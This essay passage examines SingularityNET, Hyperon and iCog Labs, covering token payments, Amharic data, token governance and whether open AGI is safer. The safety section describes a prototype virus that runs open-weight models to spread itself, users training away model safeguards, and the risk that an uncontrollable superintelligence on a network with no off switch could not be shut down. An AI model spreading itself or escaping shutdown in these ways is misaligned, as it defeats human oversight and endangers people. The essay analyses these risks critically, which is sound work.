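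This is a pity, because the marketplace could help most with payment. Anyone with a wallet can receive tokens, including a seller whom no bank or card company will serve. The young programmer from Gambela whom Aseffa imagined could at least charge a customer in Canada. The technology exists, and the obstacle is mainly legal.

Tokens put people off even where they are legal. A project called aitrenches, which proposed another way to pay, listed the obstacles for SingularityNET's customers, including payment only in tokens, the several steps needed to get them, and no automatic renewal of subscriptions. The project had an interest in finding fault, but Mafrur makes much the same complaint about wallets and tokens.

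### Downloading a model instead

Open-weight models are another way to spread AI, and they require no token or registry. In December 2026 the best of them came from Chinese laboratories and trailed the leading closed models by some months. That lag is unlikely to matter much for a program that answers farmers' questions or sorts a clinic's records.

Free, downloadable models have already changed what SingularityNET can offer. When Tsegaye wrote his essay in 2017, a marketplace of cheap services seemed a reasonable way to bring first-rate AI to a small African firm. Today such a firm can download a very good model for free, so a seller on the marketplace has to persuade it to pay for something better or more convenient.

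Even when a model is free to download, a developer who has adapted it to Amharic still needs to find customers and get paid. According to SingularityNET's description, carried by the software reseller SoftwareOne, its tools for publishers include usage statistics, testing and management of a service's finances. A seller can also combine the two routes by putting an adapted open-weight model behind a daemon. In an interview with The Cryptonomist (2025), the ASI Alliance similarly argued that a business could compare several open models on price and performance in one place.

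Other AI services might become customers too. *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* describes SingularityNET's work on a standard language for describing a service's inputs, outputs, running time and price. With such a language, a program that summarises news could find the Amharic translator by itself and pay for thousands of calls. The payment system favours heavy users like this, but the program's use of the translator would depend on somebody wanting the summaries.

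Hosting is a weaker selling point, because the marketplace leaves it to the seller. The ASI Alliance now sells hosting separately. Its press release *ASI:Cloud Exits Beta And Starts Delivering Enterprise-Grade AI Workloads* (2025) announced that developers could rent chips and run models without asking permission. Someone still has to pay for the chips. A free model or an open marketplace doesn't give a poor developer computing power or the local-language data she needs to make the model useful at home.

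### Leyu and the missing data

Data in Amharic and Tigrinya is very scarce. When the English Wikipedia had 6.6 million articles, the Amharic one had about 15,000 and the Tigrinya one had 257. Leyu, an Ethiopian platform that collects recordings from the public, aims to fill part of the gap. It comes from Betelhem Dessie's iCog, not from iCog Labs.

In early 2025, Awol reported for Shega on Leyu's launch. The company announced voice data in Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrinya, Somali and Sidama, which contributors supply and experts check. The data is free for researchers and the public, but companies pay for it. Leyu is a for-profit business that also plans to build its own models, and Dessie hopes it will give Ethiopians small paid jobs.

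The published results so far are four sets of Amharic recordings, one for each of four dialects. Leyu has put them on Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models and data:

| Dialect | Rows of data |
|---|---|
| Gojjam | 10,600 |
| Gonder | 8,990 |
| Wello | 4,860 |
| Shewa | 2,590 |

That makes about 27,000 rows, each presumably one recording with its text. According to Leyu's introduction to the collection, contributors made the recordings on their phones in everyday surroundings, and reviewers checked the sound and the transcripts by hand. The project appears there as "Leyu by gheero", with no explanation of how gheero is related to iCog.

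This work is useful, especially its attention to dialects, which a foreign company would probably skip. But it is a small part of what the launch promised, since the account holds only one of the five languages. The recordings are for teaching computers to turn speech into text, whereas the translator in the invented example would need many Amharic sentences paired with their translations in another language.

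Leyu released the recordings on an ordinary website run by one company, where anyone can download them without a token. That was probably the sensible choice for free data, because researchers already look there.

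## SingularityNET's plan for AGI and where Aseffa's views fit

SingularityNET also intended its marketplace to lead to AGI. Sales would help pay for the research, and the services would use one another for a fee, as a news summariser might use a translation service. Goertzel hoped that enough of these transactions would eventually give the network general abilities that no single service had.

The marketplace has probably done little for either aim. If CoinClear's rough estimate of minimal revenue is right, sales can't have paid for much research. It's also unclear why trade between narrow services would make them general. Today's AI agents call other programs, but most of their flexibility comes from the language model that selects those programs.

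### How Hyperon is meant to work

SingularityNET now bases its AGI research on Hyperon, which combines several kinds of AI. They share one memory, the Atomspace, which holds linked facts, rules and programs. Developers write in a language called MeTTa. Because the Atomspace can store MeTTa programs, Hyperon can in principle inspect and rewrite its own code.

Suppose a clinic wanted help deciding which patients to test for malaria. In this invented example, the parts would work together like this:

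1. A neural network reads a nurse's handwritten notes and adds an entry to the Atomspace: this patient probably has a fever.
2. MOSES, the program-breeding tool that iCog Labs works on, searches past cases and finds a short rule, such as that fever after a trip to the lowlands often means malaria.
3. The logic engine, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), applies the rule to the uncertain entry and estimates how likely malaria is.
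4. An attention system gives more computing time to the entries that seem important, so that Hyperon doesn't follow up every fact it holds.

A doctor could read the rule and the reasoning, which she couldn't do with a neural network alone. PLN can also handle records that contradict each other. Goertzel explains in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, a 2026 blog post, that it needs a consistent picture only of the part of the world it is reasoning about. But the first step, in which the neural network reads the notes, is still opaque. If the network misreads them, PLN may reason correctly from a false fact.

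Goertzel also argues that Hyperon doesn't need giant data centres. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which passes corrections back through the whole network, so the chips must exchange a lot of data quickly. He prefers predictive coding, in which each part learns mostly from its neighbours, because it suits large numbers of ordinary computers. This could matter a great deal to a country like Ethiopia, but his post includes no measurements showing that it works at scale.

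### The Lisbon releases and what followed

The ASI Alliance released Hyperon Alpha 1 and a first version of its own blockchain, ASI:Chain, in Lisbon on 13 November 2025. Alpha 1 included faster versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, and let Python programmers write code that translates into Hyperon's core language. The ASI Alliance said Alpha 1 was already fast on sparse, pattern-heavy tasks and that later modules would handle denser ones. Neural networks usually involve a lot of dense arithmetic, so the neural-network part of Hyperon was probably the least ready.

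ASI:Chain launched as a DevNet, a trial network for developers that precedes a public test network. Developers could open accounts, send test assets and try applications. ASI:Chain is a "blockDAG", so computers can add several blocks of transactions side by side instead of one after another. Goertzel wants MeTTa to be its contract language too. He said in *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, branded content in DL News, that contracts could then reason about stored knowledge as well as update balances.

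Different sections of the chain could also use different methods to agree on transactions. A press release on DL News gives the example of a section for developing regions with unreliable internet. That might help an Ethiopian seller whose connection keeps dropping. Mitchell's (2025) trade press article, *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development*, covered both releases but didn't report any independent tests.

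In February 2026 the Alliance opened ASI:Create, a shared workspace for building AI agents, to a closed group of testers. BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026) gave target dates of 2026 for the public test network and late 2026 or early 2027 for the full launch. But ASI:Chain was still a DevNet around the start of August, when Goertzel described the project's progress in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*.

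By then his team had built OmegaClaw, an agent that connects a large language model to memory and reasoning in the Atomspace. Goertzel calls it "not yet an AGI". He wants groups of these agents to help improve themselves by adding one mechanism at a time, such as a new reasoning method. The team would test the group before and after each addition, tune the new mechanism, then keep or drop it.

While working through this plan, he and his colleagues noticed that they didn't yet have the tests. They have since designed some, including mazes, mathematical proofs, software repairs and a robot garden. Narrow programs would set a baseline for each test, because solving a maze is little evidence of general intelligence if a simple maze-solver does just as well. The team could also find out why an agent fails. For example, if an agent gets lost but finds its way when given a perfect map, its own map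 was the problem.

This is a sensible way to avoid fooling themselves, but so far it is only a plan for measuring progress. Goertzel gives no score for Hyperon or OmegaClaw and says there is "no guarantee" that the process will reach human-level AGI.

Commercial systems do have benchmark scores. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, which Goertzel heads, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI agent in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goal. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. One benchmark can't settle whether Astra is an AGI, but ARC-AGI-3 tests the kind of flexible learning that Hyperon is supposed to achieve.

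The most detailed outside audit of an Alliance product covers Agentverse, a platform where fellow member Fetch.ai hosts and lists AI agents. In early 2026, Dey and Viradecha checked the roughly 204 functions that its documentation offered to programmers (*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, 2026). Some worked, but most of the newer functions for managing an individual hosted agent weren't available yet. Hayes reports that the audit found about 36,000 active agents, while Fetch.ai had advertised 2.7 to 3 million (*Beyond the Token Merger*, 2026). Hayes appears to be an AI, so the comparison needs checking.

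In 2024 Goertzel forecast an early AGI prototype in 2025. Alpha 1 meets that deadline only if a toolkit for building an AGI counts as a prototype. Digital Money Box's *In '93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized* reports that he made another forecast at a conference in Toronto in 2025. He predicted that AGI able to generalise beyond its training would launch within one to three years, which would be 2028 at the latest.

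### Who governs the project

The SingularityNET Foundation runs the project, and token holders vote on some decisions. In March 2024, SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and the data marketplace Ocean Protocol formed the ASI Alliance to bring their projects under one token. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* explains that holders of SingularityNET's AGIX and Ocean's OCEAN could swap them for Fetch.ai's FET at fixed rates. The Alliance renamed FET "ASI" but didn't create a new token, and most exchanges still list it as FET. Each foundation kept its own governance.

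CUDOS, a computing network, joined in September 2024. Ocean Protocol left in October 2025, saying it wanted independent funding and control over its token. About 81 per cent of OCEAN had already been converted to FET. According to Hayes, Ocean also complained of pressure to convert its treasury and called the Alliance's governance slow and too concerned with appearances, which Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute. The remaining members are SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and CUDOS.

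None of this gives people in poor countries much say if votes depend on tokens. Suppose 1,000 Ethiopian students hold 100 tokens each and one investment fund holds a million. One possible remedy is to count the square root of each account's tokens, which shrinks the advantage of large holders. But it fails if the fund can split its tokens among many accounts:

| Voting rule | Students' votes | Fund's votes |
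|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Square root of each account's tokens | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Square root, with the fund split into 10,000 accounts | 10,000 | 100,000 |

So a fairer rule needs a way to tell people apart as well as a different formula. The students would also have to get the tokens, which Ethiopia's ban on paying in cryptocurrency probably makes harder.

Goertzel admits that large holders can capture token votes. For ASI:Chain he proposes giving weight to reputation and setting constitutional limits on what the majority can do. An engineer at iCog Labs might then earn influence through her work instead of buying it. Reputation would do much less for a farmer who never writes code but is still affected by the network. Goertzel has also told DL News that delegated proof of stake makes the chain democratic. Token holders choose who runs the network in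 that system, but their votes are still weighted by how many tokens they hold.

### Aseffa and the end of *Homo sapiens*

Aseffa shares Goertzel's commitment to open source and much of his view of the distant future. He is a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to take people beyond their physical and mental limits. In *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt*, he predicts that AI will equal and then surpass the human mind, and says that people could lose control of it. He would rather merge with advanced AI than compete with it.

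Aseffa told Undark in 2018 that "Homo sapiens-type people" might not exist in 10 or 20 years. He was speaking at the museum in Addis Ababa that houses Lucy, the 3.2-million-year-old hominid skeleton. He expected people to become a "fully synthetic species" without the perception, memory, emotion or dreams that they value now. Even the later date, 2038, is seven years before Kurzweil's 2045. Aseffa presented this as speculation and didn't explain how billions of people would change so quickly, including the many Ethiopians who still had no electricity.

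By the pandemic, Aseffa was saying that the values of religion, culture and family, along with whatever makes people laugh and cry, should survive "whether or not we exist digitally". This is hard to reconcile with his 2018 interview, in which he predicted that emotion would disappear. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been describing what he expected in one interview and what he hoped for in the other.

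Merging wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of control either. If the machine half kept improving and the human half didn't, the machine half might soon make most of the decisions. Whoever made and maintained the technology might also control part of its users' minds, which would give Aseffa even more reason to worry about a few companies controlling AI.

Goertzel is more explicit about consent. He wouldn't consider it a catastrophe if people chose to become something else over several generations, but he would if somebody forced the change on them. He also asks less of AI than Aseffa, who wants to keep things that survival alone wouldn't guarantee. Goertzel distinguishes an AI that shares human values from one that merely never destroys or enslaves people, and thinks only the second is necessary for survival.

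They also have different priorities. iCog Labs spent its profits on teaching and on helping young Ethiopians start businesses, according to *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt*, and in interviews Aseffa talks mostly about Ethiopian education and development. Goertzel also worries about poor countries, and asks who will pay a basic income in the Central African Republic once AI takes over people's work there, but he sets that question aside to concentrate on human survival. The question of income is probably more urgent for most Ethiopians, since they could lose work to AI long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

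### Is open AGI safer?

Once people can download a dangerous AI system, nobody can take it back, and users can train away its safeguards. Critics of open AGI therefore expect it to be easier to misuse and harder to stop than a system on one company's servers. A prototype computer virus that Clark describes in *Import AI 467* gives them some evidence. It runs open-weight models on the machines it infects and uses those models to work out how to infect others.

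Goertzel agrees that ordinary open-weight models have this problem. But he thinks concentrated control is the greater danger, and his argument in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* goes roughly like this:

1. If AGI can run on ordinary, scattered computers, nobody can check that everyone has paused. This is his objection to Anthropic, which wants the option of a verified pause.
2. An American lead, which OpenAI wants, won't contain AGI either, because others catch up within months.
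3. AGI will therefore spread, and people can choose only what kind of AGI it is.
4. A network whose reasoning people can inspect is safer than either a secretive company or a crowd of copied black boxes.
5. If much of the network's intelligence comes from its shared knowledge and its many participants, someone who steals the code gets only a weak copy.
6. A network with many owners is more likely to serve the public than a company working for shareholders or a state seeking power.

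The first step depends on Hyperon, or something like it, succeeding. The leading models need large data centres, which governments can find and monitor. If AGI also needs them, a verified pause is at least possible. If Hyperon makes them unnecessary, Goertzel's work will have helped to remove that option. He could reply that someone else would eventually make the same discovery, but a delay of even a few years might be valuable.

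OmegaClaw is also harder to inspect than step 4 suggests, because it contains a large language model, which is a black box. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel says the team is gradually moving control from the language model to the Atomspace, so the present system can be inspected only partly.

Step 5 matters most, and it conflicts with Aseffa's reason for wanting open source, which is to let anyone download the tools and build products independently. Goertzel's network is safe only if a downloaded copy isn't worth much by itself. A student in Gambela with a poor connection would then, like the thief, have the code but not most of the intelligence. Goertzel has promised a second post on a cryptographic method to make copying even harder. If it works, poor countries will depend even more on staying connected.

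He acknowledges other weaknesses. A terrorist might need an advantage in only one field, such as engineering a virus, and no network can recall a virus after its release. A government might rebuild enough of the network to use it alone. He also says that preventing powerful members from capturing governance is an unsolved problem. On bioweapons, he answers that secrecy may fail too, since spies can steal a company's model. That's true, but even temporary secrecy limits how many people can misuse a model, so the critics have the better argument here.

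In their June 2025 article, Goertzel and Dessie wanted alignment, meaning AI that acts in people's interests, to grow out of collaboration instead of fixed guardrails. This makes sense for questions on which cultures differ, because rules written in California may suit Ethiopia badly, but less sense for bioweapons, where a fixed refusal would serve almost everyone. Goertzel seems to accept part of this point in his later post, since constitutional limits are a kind of guardrail. In a debate with Liron Shapira, a critic who warns of AI catastrophe, he also suggested that a superintelligence might well become compassionate even if it started out "kind of nasty". If he's wrong, running one on a network with no central off switch would be dangerous, because it would be hard to shut down.

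### Tsegaye's call for oversight

Aseffa's colleague Tsegaye is much more worried about superintelligence than Goertzel is. In *Beyond the Hype*, Tsegaye (2024) calls for a system of checks and balances on its development. He criticises governments and companies that race for power, "accelerationists" who dismiss the risks, and "doomers" who reject any advance in AI. He also criticises idealists who would replace humanity with synthetic life. Tsegaye doesn't name Aseffa, but that last description fits what Aseffa predicted in 2018, though not the hopes he expressed later.

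Tsegaye asks whether poorer countries could afford superintelligence, and which part of humanity it would save. Aseffa answers neither question in his interviews. If only rich people could afford to merge with machines, the result would be the concentration of power he fears.

Tsegaye warns that a small group of regulators could become "a new form of tyranny", so he wants governments, international bodies, companies and civil society to share the job of regulating. Goertzel similarly wants shared control, but Tsegaye wants institutions that can set limits from outside. He doesn't explain who would enforce those limits or what would happen if the institutions disagreed. His one firm recommendation is compulsory education about superintelligence from elementary school, which is the part of his essay closest to Aseffa's work.

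### Is AGI a good goal for Africa?

Some African critics doubt that the continent should want AGI at all. In one article from the Global Center on AI Governance's series on Africa, the argument rests on the meaning of "intelligence". AI researchers usually use the word to mean abstract reasoning and productivity, while people in Zambia, for example, also count responsibility towards others. A machine could surpass people at reasoning and productivity without being at all responsible towards others. Aseffa might agree, since his list of things worth keeping includes families and laughter.

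The article also points out that Africans already take part in AI, but too often in its worst jobs, such as mining minerals in Congo or moderating harmful content in Kenya. This challenges the idea that Africa's main problem is exclusion from AI. Spreading the finished tools wouldn't by itself improve those jobs. iCog Labs is a partial exception because its staff do skilled engineering, but for most of its history they did it for foreign clients. Owning a share of the network might change that more than writing code for it would.

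Finally, the article points to the water and energy that AGI research consumes. That objection is strongest against giant data centres, so it would be weaker against Hyperon if Hyperon could run on ordinary computers. But a clinic that needs a malaria program this year can use a much smaller system without waiting for AGI.
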